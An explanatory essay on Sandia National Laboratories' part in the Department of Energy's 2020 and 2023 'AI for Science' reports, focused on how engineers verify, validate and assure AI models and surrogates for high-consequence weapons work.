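# Sandia National Laboratories and the Department of Energy's two AI for Science reports

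## Sandia, its sponsor and the problem of trusting a model

Sandia National Laboratories is one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories, alongside Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex and pays for much of its basic physical science. In 2019 and again in 2022, the department's laboratories brought researchers together to work out what artificial intelligence could do for them, and each round of meetings produced a long public report. Both rounds considered when to trust an AI model in work where an error could do severe harm. Sandia faces the same question in its routine work, and its staff took part both times, though their influence on the reports is hard to document.

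### What Sandia does

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of the weapon that produces the nuclear yield, which Los Alamos compares to a car's engine. Sandia designs and tests nearly all the components around it, which prepare and fire the weapon. Sandia is also the lead systems integrator, responsible for making the parts of the weapon and its delivery vehicle work together from early development until the weapon is dismantled. In the lab's *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, deputy director Laura McGill explains that Sandia does not make all the decisions but has to see that someone makes them in time.

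Sandia's engineers must design weapons that always work when authorized and never work otherwise, a rule they call "always/never." The two requirements conflict because each barrier added to prevent accidental firing is another part that can fail when the weapon has to work.

Weapons are the core of the laboratory's work, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026) also lists satellite sensors that watch for nuclear activity, nuclear emergency response, the protection of critical infrastructure and energy research. The laboratory has about 16,300 staff, 7,500 of them with advanced degrees, and its operating costs were $5.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. Its headquarters are in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and it has a second laboratory in Livermore, California. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia under a government contract, so a Sandia employee named on a federal report is normally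 a contractor's expert rather than an official who can make commitments for the government.

### Two offices in one department

The contract is with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. Congress created it in 2000, partly out of worry about security in the weapons complex, and the law limits what the department's other officials can direct it to do. NNSA maintains the warhead stockpile, works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and supplies the Navy's reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). It oversees eight research and production sites, including the three weapons laboratories. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $25.4 billion, and it asked for $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security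 Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

The Office of Science conducts most of the Department of Energy's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology, and oversees 10 of the department's 17 national laboratories. Congress gave it $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Its laboratories mostly produce results that other scientists can repeat, dispute and correct, but a weapons laboratory produces hardware that has to work the first time it is needed. The weapons laboratory also cannot publish much of the data behind that hardware.

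This division matters for reading the two AI reports because they had different sponsors. Stevens, Nichols and Yelick's *AI for Science* (2020), published in February 2020, covers four "town halls" held from July to October 2019. Stevens, Nichols and Yelick chaired the meetings on behalf of Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, all Office of Science laboratories. The Department of Energy's catalogue entry lists the department and those three laboratories as sponsors. Carter, Feddema and colleagues' *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), dated May 2023, covers workshops held in 2022. The department's entry for this report names both the Office of Science and NNSA, so the weapons side of the department had a formal place in the second effort. The sponsorship listed for the first report does not show such a role.

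### What such a report is for

The department uses "town hall" to mean an open meeting of researchers who spend most of their time in small breakout sessions and whose notes go into a report. Stevens, Taylor and colleagues described the AI town halls as "Modeled after the Exascale Series in 2007" in slides presenting the 2020 report, also titled *AI for Science*.

An exascale computer performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. In April, May and June 2007, the same three laboratories, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne, held three meetings for about 450 researchers on what such a machine would be good for. The department's computing office had already proposed a ten-year initiative, and the organizers wanted "community input" for possible research programs. *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* (Simon, Zacharia and Stevens, 2007) predicted that exascale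 machines would probably arrive around 2022 if things went on as usual, and called for immediate government investment, which might bring them as early as 2017.

A very large program followed, though not directly. Nichols, Stevens and Yelick (2019), in *AI for Science Town Halls*, traced the path from the 2007 meetings through more than ten further workshops to the Exascale Computing Initiative, whose software and applications project grew to over 1,000 people. The first machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, came online in 2022, a decade and a half after the 2007 workshops according to The Next Platform. The organizers had forecast that date if nothing was done to speed up the work. The town halls gave the laboratories an agreed case to take to Washington, though it would be too generous to credit them with the machine.

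The organizers of the AI meetings hoped for something similar but acknowledged that nobody had promised it. In September 2019, after three of the four town halls, Nichols and colleagues told a department advisory committee that the final steps would depend on the department's long-term goals, and they left open the question of "program versus project". In a town hall report, researchers argue for work they would like to do. The report does not bind any office or allot money. Congress does that in annual authorization and appropriation acts.

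Reports can also go some time without leading to further work. Jack Dongarra, a veteran supercomputing researcher, told the Exascale Computing Project near its end that the 2019 AI meetings were well attended and the reports were written, but then the pandemic slowed everything down. "The follow-on isn't there," he said. A passage on trustworthy AI in either report is therefore good evidence of what the participants thought worth asking for, but poor evidence of what the department went on to do.

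### Why a weapons laboratory depends on models

The United States conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which the Clinton administration extended in 1993 and later administrations kept. Since then the laboratories have judged the condition of aging warheads without such tests, an approach known as stockpile stewardship. Congress and the executive branch have occasionally debated whether it is enough.

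The policy has become less settled. In 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the order was hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy does the testing and constantly runs non-explosive tests. Members of Congress were still asking about the order at hearings in the spring of 2026. NNSA (2026) announced an underground experiment in Nevada on September 30 that used a conventional chemical explosive. As of early December 2026, no nuclear explosive test appears to have followed the order.

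Sandia's own components are not nuclear, and its engineers can and do test them, but full-scale tests are expensive and hardware is scarce. After a review of the W87-1, a warhead now in development, the program deferred two system-level tests, brought one forward and canceled another that would have added no useful data. In August 2026 Sandia used rockets to drive a prototype nuclear weapons transporter, loaded with mock weapons, into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash test of the vehicle. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reported that the engineers will use the data to build a simulation tool for many other kinds of crash, so conclusions about those crashes will have to rest on two full-scale tests.

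Rare failures make the shortage worse. If a device fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, an engineer needs that chance to be under 5%, which requires roughly n = 3/p trials without a failure. That means 3,000 trials for a limit of one in a thousand, and three million for one in a million. Even if all 1,054 US nuclear tests had been flawless trials of one identical device, which they were not, they would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. Nobody can demonstrate the "never" in "always/never" by repetition. Engineers have to rely on an understanding of how the device behaves, and much of that understanding now takes the form of computer models.

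### The vocabulary of trust

Engineers separate several questions that everyday speech runs together under "is the model accurate?"

**Verification** is checking that a model or code correctly implements its specification or equations. An engineer might verify a simulation of heat flowing through a component by running a case with a known exact solution and seeing whether the code reproduces it. A learned model often has no governing equation to check against. In that case, verification covers simpler checks, such as whether the model was trained on the intended data and whether that data included any test cases.

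**Validation** means checking that the model is adequate for its intended application or decision, usually by comparing its results with measurements taken under similar conditions. A code can pass the first check but fail validation if, for example, it solves its heat equation perfectly but the real component melts and the equation has no term for melting. Validation applies only to a particular use of a model, so a model that is good enough for ranking early designs may be useless for certifying the final one.

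**Uncertainty quantification** is estimating how far a model's output may be from the truth, and why. The reasons matter because they call for different remedies. More measurements will help when there is too little data, but they will not reduce real variation between manufactured units, and they may never reveal a physical effect that the model leaves out.

A **surrogate model** is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Carter and colleagues also use the term for models fitted to measured data, and they report speedups from 100 times to more than a billion times. Surrogates appeal to a weapons laboratory because estimating uncertainty can take thousands of runs, and a simulation that occupies a whole supercomputer can be run only a few times. A surrogate makes thousands of runs feasible but adds its own error.

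**Assurance** is the evidence that an AI model was built, trained and deployed so that it is fit for its intended use. It includes the other checks and also covers where the data came from, what use the developers intended, and what stops somebody from using the model for another purpose.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a small power supply has to deliver at least 7 volts. Engineers test many units at temperatures from 20 to 80 °C, train a surrogate on most of the results, and test it on the rest, where its average error is 2%. They then use the surrogate to predict the output at 120 °C, and it gives 8.0 volts, comfortably above the minimum.

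At least two different components fit the tests equally well. In one, the voltage falls steadily as the temperature rises. In the other, it falls the same way up to 100 °C, where an insulating material softens and the output collapses.

| Temperature | True voltage, steady decline | True voltage, insulator softens at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 °C | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 °C | 8.4 | 8.4 |
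| 120 °C | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Both components give the same results in every test between 20 and 80 °C, so they produce the same surrogate with the same 2% score. At 120 °C its prediction is right for the first component and twice the true value for the second, an error of 100%. A steeper collapse could make the error arbitrarily large without changing any test result. The 2% therefore sets no limit on the error at 120 °C, because it is an average over conditions that do not include that temperature. Carter and colleagues write that the accuracy of "black box" surrogates, which relate inputs to outputs with no physics built in, "tends to be poor" outside the region of the training data.

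Even within the tested range, an average error of 2% doesn't rule out large errors in individual cases. If 95 out of 100 held-out cases are off by 1% and the other five by 21%, the average is still 2%.

More tests between 20 and 80 °C might cut the average error to 0.2%, but they would not rule out either component. An error bar computed by the surrogate also offers little protection. Some methods produce wider bars farther from the data, but the width depends on an assumption about how smoothly the voltage changes, and here the only evidence for that assumption comes from temperatures at which nothing had softened yet.

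Hot tests at 120 °C and at intermediate temperatures would help, provided their results were not used to build the surrogate. A reading close to 8 volts would rule out the collapse for the unit tested, but a claim about the whole production run would require testing more units. If engineers drew 59 units at random and found the surrogate within 5% on every one at 120 °C, they could be 95% confident that it would be within 5% for at least 95% of all units. Up to one unit in twenty could still have a larger error, which may be tolerable in a consumer product but hardly in a weapon.

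Physics can provide some of the evidence needed to trust the model. A laboratory measurement showing that the insulator stays solid up to 180 °C would rule out the second component in the table, and a verified simulation of the power supply, validated against a few hot tests, would make the steady decline more believable. Such evidence can rule out only the failure mechanisms that somebody has thought of. If hot tests are impossible, the developers can restrict the surrogate to 20–80 °C and have the software reject requests outside that range. This prevents misuse, but the voltage at 120 °C remains unknown.

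## The 2019 town halls and the 2020 report

The first of the four town halls took place at Argonne, near Chicago, on July 22 and 23, 2019. Oak Ridge in Tennessee held the second in August, Berkeley in California held the third in September, and the last was at a Washington hotel on October 22 and 23. The organizers had expected 200 to 300 researchers at each meeting, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Science Town Hall*. Registrations ranged from 273 in Washington to 357 at Argonne. In their slides on the report, Stevens and colleagues gave a total of 1,309, plus 100 people who followed the Berkeley meeting online. Some people registered more than once, and the combined list at the back of the 2020 report, which gives almost everyone a single entry, has roughly 1,100 names.

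At the three laboratory meetings, participants spent the first day in sessions on scientific fields such as materials or climate, and the second in sessions on methods and technology. Each session was to have two scientific co-leads, a scribe and a technical writer. Sessions lasted two or three hours, and each group then had ten minutes, or five at Berkeley, to report to the whole meeting.

The Washington meeting worked differently, with 15 sessions that had nearly the same titles as 15 of the 16 chapters in the eventual report. Its agenda ended with a working lunch on "Coordination of Town Hall Report." By then the organizers were turning notes from three meetings into chapters.

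### Where Sandia staff took part

The combined list has 62 entries for Sandia, about 6% of the names, including one shared with the University of California, Berkeley. The other two weapons laboratories have fewer entries, with about 50 for Los Alamos and about 20 for Livermore.

Twelve Sandia researchers co-led sessions. The agendas in the 2020 report mostly omit affiliations, but all twelve appear under Sandia in the list of registrants.

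| Meeting | Session | Sandia co-leads | Other co-leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Materials, chemistry and nanoscience (one of two) | Steve Plimpton | Swart (Los Alamos) |
| Argonne | Convergence of simulation and data methods (one of two) | Justin Newcomer | Hauck (Oak Ridge) |
| Oak Ridge | Model applicability and characterization | Justin Newcomer | Christian, Lu (Oak Ridge) |
| Oak Ridge | Decision support | Cynthia Phillips | Archibald, Potok (Oak Ridge) |
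| Oak Ridge | Software environments and research | Eric Cyr | Patton, Hill (Oak Ridge) |
| Oak Ridge | Hardware and architecture | Kenneth Alvin | Schuman, Humble (Oak Ridge) |
| Berkeley | Transportation and mobility | Timothy Berg | Chan (Berkeley) |
| Berkeley | Smart grid | William Hart | Bent (Los Alamos) |
| Berkeley | Foundations and challenges of deep learning | Tamara Kolda | Smidt (Berkeley) |
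| Berkeley | Foundations of traditional machine learning | Justin Newcomer, Ali Pinar | none |
| Berkeley | Machine learning with limited data | Jeremy Templeton, Janine Bennett | none |
| Berkeley | Uncertainty quantification | Habib Najm | Barajas-Solano (Pacific Northwest) |

The printed agenda lists "Cynthia Phillip" with no affiliation, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Town Hall* lists "Cindy Phillip" of Sandia. The surname should be "Phillips", since the only registrant who fits is Cynthia Phillips of Sandia.

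These are 12 of the 67 breakout sessions at the first three meetings, and nine of the 12 concerned methods, software or hardware. Sandia's role was largest at Berkeley, where Kolda also coordinated all eight sessions on mathematical foundations. Sandia staff co-led four of the eight, and in two of those no other laboratory shared the lead.

At the Washington town hall, every session co-lead came from Argonne, Oak Ridge or Berkeley, according to the affiliations in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019). No one from Sandia appears among the 2020 report's chapter leads or on its list of 85 people who "made significant contributions to the final content." The three organizing laboratories employed 79 of those 85. Livermore and Los Alamos had one each, so Sandia was not singled out, but it received no writing credit even though it had co-led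 a good share of the technical sessions at the earlier town halls. Sandia staff may have commented on drafts informally, which a list of credits would not show.

### Assurance as a grand challenge

Chapter 10 of the 2020 report, on the foundations of AI, starts from the complaint that practical machine learning "remains predominantly an art." Stevens and colleagues set out three grand challenges. The first is to build scientific knowledge into models, the second is to "Establish assurance for AI," and the third is to make learning more efficient.

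They reduce the question of whether a model is fit for its intended use to "whether and when an AI model can be trusted." The word "when" implies that trust depends on particular conditions as well as the job.

Part of the challenge for developers is knowing whether the training data contain enough information to teach the task without also teaching spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the data by accident. Suppose an inspector trains a model to find cracked parts in photographs, and the photographer used a yellow lamp for the cracked parts only. A model that detects only yellow light will score 100%, even on photographs held back for testing, because they come from the same collection.

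Stevens and colleagues take this up under validation. They want to know whether the model is "making the right decision for the right reason," and they point out that a single training dataset usually cannot settle it. Somebody has to form a hypothesis, typically a counterfactual one, and design an experiment to test it. In the example, the inspector would photograph a sound part under the yellow lamp and see whether the model calls it cracked. The chapter assigns this work to the AI model, which would learn to construct the hypothesis and design the experiment. That may be a good way to do science, but it is a strange way to get assurance, because the model under suspicion would be helping to set its own test. (In the report's introduction the point comes out nearly reversed: validation is vital "regardless of whether" the model has the right reason. It looks like an editing slip.)

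Chapter 10 also has a list of questions for the developers of any particular model:

- Why does the model work for this problem?
- What internal representations of the data did it learn?
- How can its behavior be explained?
- How confident is it in its predictions, given the various sources of uncertainty and its inductive biases, which are the assumptions built into its design?

Good answers would let researchers explain what happens inside a network in the concepts of their own field. Stevens and colleagues say people need such explanations to decide whether to trust a system, and engineers need them to work out why it went wrong.

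### How far a guarantee can go

A developer with assurance in this sense could say whether the model resists deliberate attack and whether its errors "can be meaningfully bounded." One kind of bound, from statistical learning theory, depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. If the model learns from *n* examples drawn at random, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same source will exceed its training error rate by at most about √(*d*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With *d* = 1,000 and *n* = 100,000, that comes to 0.1, or ten percentage points.

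Chapter 9, on AI for computer science, concludes that if *d* has no limit, nobody can guarantee the performance of any learned solution, however sophisticated the design or large the computer. Even when *d* is finite, it is often greater than *n* in a large neural network, and the bound then allows an error rate above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only data "from the same source", which excludes a surrogate trained on a power supply at 20–80 °C and used at 120 °C.

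The same chapter lists problems that no algorithm can solve in full, such as recognizing every new computer virus, and cites a 2019 proof that learnability itself can be undecidable. Stevens and colleagues therefore want tools to establish that machine learning can solve a problem before anyone relies on a solution. These impossibility results apply only to methods that must be right in every case, so a virus detector can still catch most real viruses. That level of reliability is good enough for most scientific work, but not for an engineer who has to show that something will never happen.

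Chapter 10 says that established uncertainty methods apply where a model is tied to physics, but that classifiers can be so sensitive that a change invisible to the human eye produces a wrong answer. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is 0.1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, even though the picture looks the same.

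One principled remedy is a Bayesian neural network. Ordinary training settles on a single value for each weight in the network. The Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights *w*, given the training data *D*, and averages the predictions over all of them:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

If the plausible settings produce different outputs *y* for an input *x*, the spread serves as a warning. The integral is hard to compute because it has one dimension for each of the network's weights, which often number in the millions. Stevens and colleagues call such approaches "computationally intractable for many AI problems" and ask for methods that need less computation. Even an exact calculation would cover only the settings that one network design allows, so it could miss an effect that none of them represents.

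The chapter uses "robustness" to mean the ability to cope with errors in the input or in the program's execution, with attacks, and with rare events that may be missing from the training data. Its most practical suggestion is to identify the ranges of input or training data beyond which errors become unacceptably large.

None of this amounts to a procedure. Chapter 10 sets no acceptable error rate for any use and doesn't say who would decide whether a model had passed. Chapter 9 is more specific. Its goals for automated programming include novices finishing tasks in a tenth of the time experts now need, and automated tests that cover at least 95% of the code. The assurance challenge has no comparable target. It gives a useful overview of the problem, but a laboratory that had to approve a model the following month would have found little in it to apply.

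### Attacks and "verifiable trust"

In Chapter 9, Stevens and colleagues warn that when the department's laboratories rely on machine learning in energy applications, scientific facilities and systems that control physical equipment, they add "a new part of the system that can be attacked." An attacker can taint the training data so that the model learns something false, feed the model false sensor readings once it is in operation, or exploit the fragility of the algorithm itself.

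The passage calls it critical to detect tainted data and false readings and to measure how confident an algorithm is in its output, but it describes existing methods as mostly "ad hoc and heuristic." Its main example of a newer method is adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately misleading inputs to the training set so that the model learns to resist them. This helps against doctored inputs similar to those the developers tried, but it does little about tainted training data. A false temperature reading may also look normal, and detecting it then takes a second sensor or a physical model of the expected temperature.

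The introduction applies the same worry to power grids and other infrastructure. Digital attacks unfold in milliseconds, so Stevens and colleagues consider it increasingly necessary to take people out of the loop when defending against them. They also say that operators will need new ways to validate and test AI before they entrust critical services to it, with "verifiable trust being as important as the capabilities themselves." Together, the two statements set a higher standard of proof than either does alone, because if no human can step in during an attack, the evidence that the system will work as intended has to exist before anyone switches it on.

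### National security at the margin

Stevens and colleagues give only civilian examples of high-consequence applications in Chapter 10: advanced manufacturing, the generation, storage and distribution of energy, automated health diagnostics and the control of large scientific facilities. None of the 16 chapters is devoted to national security. The introduction mentions it in passing, in a sentence about sensitive data, which researchers need for life sciences, energy infrastructure "and even national security."

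Security experts did attend. Besides the staff of the three weapons laboratories, five NNSA employees registered, and a National Security Agency researcher spoke on a panel in Washington. But the organizers had set out to discuss science, and the Office of Science's computing research program sponsored the Washington meeting.

Most of Chapter 10's requirements for a model would make sense to a weapons engineer, but the main argument for them would seem less familiar. The chapter calls assurance vital because models for scientific and high-consequence uses "would otherwise fail to be adopted." In weapons work, the greater danger is that somebody adopts a model without assurance. The chapter says near its end that minimizing risk is especially important in high-consequence applications, but it does not develop the point. It also does not consider how anyone outside a program could check a model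 trained on classified data.

The follow-up also extended to the department's Office of Science. In September 2020, a subcommittee of the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC 2020) recommended a ten-year AI program for the office, with funding on the scale of the exascale effort. The subcommittee repeated the demand for "provable correctness and performance" and for measured uncertainty, explicitly for "the science context."

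### From the sessions to the chapter

Several sessions that Sandia staff co-led have counterparts in Chapter 10. The closest match is the Berkeley session on limited data, which Templeton and Bennett led without a partner from another laboratory. Its agenda entry mentions Bayesian methods and "statistical sampling design." Chapter 10 opens with the problem that training data may be scarce in "the most complex, dynamic, and high consequence of applications," and the question of which techniques suit different sampling scenarios. Scarce data, sampling and high consequences are also typical of Sandia's work.

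Kolda's session on deep learning covered generalization and failure modes, and Chapter 10 calls for a careful account of the limits of generalization. The title of Newcomer's Oak Ridge session, on model applicability, resembles the chapter's definition of validation. His Argonne session on combining simulation with data is relevant to the chapter's passage about surrogates. Najm's session has the same title as the passage on uncertainty quantification. Najm's *Future of UQ* lists Bayesian training of neural networks and the separation of correlation from causality as research opportunities, and both topics appear in the chapter.

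These matches are suggestive, but they don't establish who wrote what. Researchers across the field were discussing the same topics. Argonne alone held two sessions on optimization, uncertainty and statistics, with co-leads from Argonne, Oak Ridge, Livermore and Los Alamos. Chapter 10 also cites an earlier report, the Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (2019), whose organizers included Najm and Stefan Wild of Argonne. An idea could therefore have reached the chapter without being discussed at a town hall.

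Wild is a better candidate for authorship than anyone at Sandia. He co-led sessions on mathematical methods at all four meetings and was both a chapter lead and a member of the writing team. The report lists its chapter leads by laboratory rather than by chapter, but Wild, David Womble of Oak Ridge and Prabhat of Berkeley were all chapter leads and led the Washington session on "Machine Learning Foundations and Open Problems," so they probably led Chapter 10. Even less connects the security passage in Chapter 9 with Sandia. Sean Peisert of Berkeley led the only session devoted to cybersecurity and privacy, and researchers from Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley led the Washington session corresponding to the chapter.

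Womble worked at Sandia for 30 years before moving to Oak Ridge in October 2017, and was deputy for the program that developed simulation to support Sandia's nuclear weapons work, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dr. David Womble*. He would have known a weapons laboratory's reasons for distrusting an unvalidated model. But he attended the town halls as head of Oak Ridge's AI program, so his link to Sandia was personal.

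## The 2022 workshops and the 2023 report

Sandia was one of the six laboratories that organized the second effort's three workshops in the summer of 2022. Each workshop paired an Office of Science laboratory with a weapons laboratory.

| Dates in 2022 | Host | Organizers | AI approaches discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 14–16 | Tennessee State University, Nashville | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Surrogate models; prediction and control of complex engineered systems |
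| July 26–28 | University of California, Davis | Berkeley, Livermore | Inferring properties and designing materials to order; foundation models |
| August 16–18 | Bowie State University, Maryland | Argonne, Sandia | Robotics for autonomous discovery; programming and software engineering |

These meetings were by invitation, unlike the town halls. Argonne National Laboratory announced that each would bring together more than 200 researchers, and that the resulting report could support program planning and investment priorities. The combined list of registrants has about 410 entries. Of these, 34 are from Sandia, representing 33 people because one is listed twice. Los Alamos and Livermore each had about as many, whereas in 2019 Sandia had registered the most of the three.

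John Feddema, a senior manager in Sandia's computing research center, represented Sandia on the program committee. The committee had one member from each of the six lead laboratories, and all six are named on the report's cover. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) had described the laboratory's work on trusted AI to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop in November 2021. Four more Sandia researchers are among the report's 39 "key contributors": Tommie Catanach, Ron Oldfield, Siva Rajamanickam and Jaideep Ray. Argonne, Berkeley, Livermore and Oak Ridge had seven each. Sandia had received no writing credit in the 2020 report.

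Sandia staff chaired or co-chaired six of the 20 breakout sessions at the Bowie State workshop. Rajamanickam chaired a session on AI hardware and small computers placed at instruments, Danny Dunlavy one on data-intensive science, and Catanach one on mathematics and foundations. Feddema co-chaired a session on advanced manufacturing, Steve Buerger one on automation in "inhospitable environments," and Clayton Hughes one on hardware architectures. Oldfield gave the opening talk on security. The agendas for the Nashville and Davis workshops, where participants discussed surrogates, control systems and foundation models, do not list session leaders.

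### Six approaches and a chapter for NNSA

The report has 19 chapters. Six describe AI approaches, and four discuss their use in the department's mission areas. Another five cover shared technologies, such as software and mathematics, and the last four deal with workforce and ethics, scale, computing resources and data infrastructure. This time NNSA guided the work jointly with the Office of Science, and Chapter 10 is entirely about NNSA's missions.

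The other large change since 2020 was the arrival of language models. ChatGPT grew to 100 million users while the laboratories were compiling the report. Carter and colleagues were especially interested in foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Some very large models had shown "emergent" capabilities, ones that nobody had planned or expected, such as adapting to a new task with little additional training data.

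Carter and colleagues see this as both an opportunity for science and a reason to study the risks. They cite an April 2023 open letter from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which warned of errors, biased recommendations, lost privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They also say that such models need far more extensive evaluation than current simulations do. Emergence complicates verification in particular, because nobody writes a specification for a capability they didn't plan, so engineers have nothing to check it against until they discover it.

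### The case for scale

Carter and colleagues wrote that "the most promising advances in AI result from scale." They said the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4 took months of dedicated time on an exascale platform. They expected the department's Frontier and Aurora machines to have nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system by late 2023. They proposed campaigns on the scale of the exascale project, each with hundreds of participants, because they thought the incremental, grassroots adoption that had seemed sensible in 2019 would leave the country behind its rivals.

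They also argued that processors are no longer improving fast enough to make simulations much finer, so learned models would have to make up the difference. Making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer would take a computer ten thousand times more powerful, because the number of cells grows 1,000-fold and the time steps usually have to be ten times shorter.

Chapter 12 of the report, however, warns that the resources needed to train ever larger models "could become unsustainable." According to Chapter 17, producing the training data for a single surrogate could take tens to hundreds of runs of the full simulation, and the new methods could overwhelm the department's computers. Larger models also do little for a laboratory whose most important data are scarce.

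The report argues that a foundation model can cope with scarce data by drawing on related data and established physics, so that it needs few examples of each new task. This is convincing for work such as searching technical documents, where one document resembles another. It is less convincing for rare failures, because a large body of data about working components may contain no trace of the mechanism that eventually breaks one.

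### AI across the life of a weapon

Chapter 10 is mainly about speed. NNSA can take more than a decade to get from a weapon's design to its first production unit, and the chapter's "most aggressive goal" is to make that time much shorter. The chapter builds on a machine learning initiative that NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program started at the three weapons laboratories in fiscal year 2019. It sets five grand challenges.

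| Area | Proposed AI system | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Identifies new materials for extreme conditions | Slow simulations, costly experiments |
| Design | A "master model" of materials or physics, adaptable to many design tasks | Knowing when to trust the model; explaining unexpected results |
| Manufacturing and certification | Adjusts production as it runs and automates the qualification of parts | Small production runs, hazardous materials |
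| Deployment and surveillance | A digital twin of every deployed system in the stockpile | Few failures to learn from; no models of aging devices |
| Nonproliferation | Detects and locates foreign nuclear weapons activity | Very few real events; adversaries who hide them |

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system that engineers keep up to date with data from that system.

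The design proposal includes the chapter's most specific mechanism for trust. Engineers would start with an existing simulation and replace its slowest parts with surrogates. Each time the simulation called one of those parts, the software would estimate the surrogate's uncertainty. If the uncertainty was acceptable, the software would use the surrogate's answer. Otherwise it would run the original physics code and add the case to the training data.

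This is a sensible design, but its safeguards take time. Suppose a surrogate takes a thousandth of the time of the code it replaces, and the software falls back on the original in a fraction *f* of calls. If checking the uncertainty takes no time, the speedup is 1/(0.001 + *f*), which is 1,000 with no fallbacks, about 91 if *f* is 1%, and about 10 if *f* is 10%. But Carter and colleagues say in Chapter 17 that measuring reliability usually requires a large ensemble of models. Running 100 such surrogates instead of one would limit the speedup to 10, even if the software never fell back.

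The mechanism also depends on the surrogate giving wide error bars when its predictions are wrong. If the surrogate in the power supply example gave a wrong answer with a narrow error bar at 120 °C, the software would accept it without running the physics code. Carter and colleagues list reliable uncertainty estimates among the advances the master model still needs.

### Parts that are "born qualified"

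Designing, making, testing and qualifying a custom component often takes a decade or longer, and Carter and colleagues think AI could cut that time by half or more. Sensors would monitor each part during manufacture, and a learned model would certify that the part met every requirement. Such parts would be "born qualified" and need no further time-consuming inspection. But inspection is also how engineers would find out that the model was certifying bad parts. They would presumably have to keep inspecting some of them, but the chapter doesn't discuss how large a sample they would need.

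Radiation-hardened chips are one example of why NNSA cannot simply copy industry. Making a modern chip typically takes more than 700 steps, and a single lot of wafers may generate over a terabyte of process data. Commercial manufacturers learn quickly from their mistakes because they make so many chips. NNSA needs about 100,000 times fewer, so its yields improve more slowly. The proposal is to use AI to extract more information from each small batch and "virtualize" the learning that industry gets from volume.

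Industry's tools also come with less evidence than a weapons laboratory needs. The chapter says commercial AI has "more relaxed, or no, requirements" for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. It calls on the national laboratories to supply that rigor so that others can use the techniques in higher-consequence applications.

### Too few failures to learn from

The weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year and report to the president. When they find a failure, staff can spend months searching design, manufacturing and test documents for the cause. The 2023 report proposes a language model to search and summarize those documents, which could save much of that time. This is one of the report's more modest proposals because an engineer could check each document the model found.

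Predicting failures is harder. Money and hardware limit the number of tests, and engineers often run them on different equipment from that originally used to approve the part. Many of these systems exist in small numbers and few have failed, so a classifier has almost no examples of failure to learn from. Carter and colleagues propose training it on simulated failures instead.

The chapter is inconsistent about whether physics models can yet generate the synthetic data that predicting rare defects may require. Its list of opportunities describes the models as mature enough, but its list of challenges, a page later, says that the necessary models of aged materials and digital twins of aging devices "do not yet exist." The second statement is more specific and seems more reliable. Even a good simulation would produce only the kinds of failure that its developers had included.

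Carter and colleagues also want many more sensors on deployed systems and in their surroundings. More data would help, but the chapter does not weigh that benefit against the risk of putting another part inside a weapon. Sandia's engineers already have to consider how each added part could fail.

Nonproliferation analysts have the opposite problem, with huge amounts of data and very few events that matter. They look for signs of weapons work in satellite and seismic data, scientific publications, shipping records and social media. As an invented example, suppose a system screens ten million records, ten of which reflect real weapons activity. It catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The analysts receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones, and a government trying to hide its work will make the real ones look ordinary. The chapter therefore calls for ways to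 audit how developers built and trained a model and how it reached each prediction, but does not specify who would do the auditing.

Classified data get little attention, though they affect nearly all of this work. Chapter 17 offers federated learning as a partial remedy for data that cannot be shared. Each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends only its changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them. In *AI for Security*, at the Bowie State workshop, Oldfield (2022) instead cited the exascale project as an example of open collaboration around classified missions, and noted that the arrangement had taken years to develop.

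### The investments requested

Chapter 10 does not specify a funding amount. Its first request is for training data from weapons and nonproliferation work. For each dataset, an expert from the laboratories would have to choose learning tasks, convert the data into a form models can use, write down the physical laws that constrain them, and label examples. According to the chapter, NNSA cannot delegate this work outside the laboratories. The chapter also requests specialized computer hardware, better data collection at experimental facilities, and software that combines AI with physics codes.

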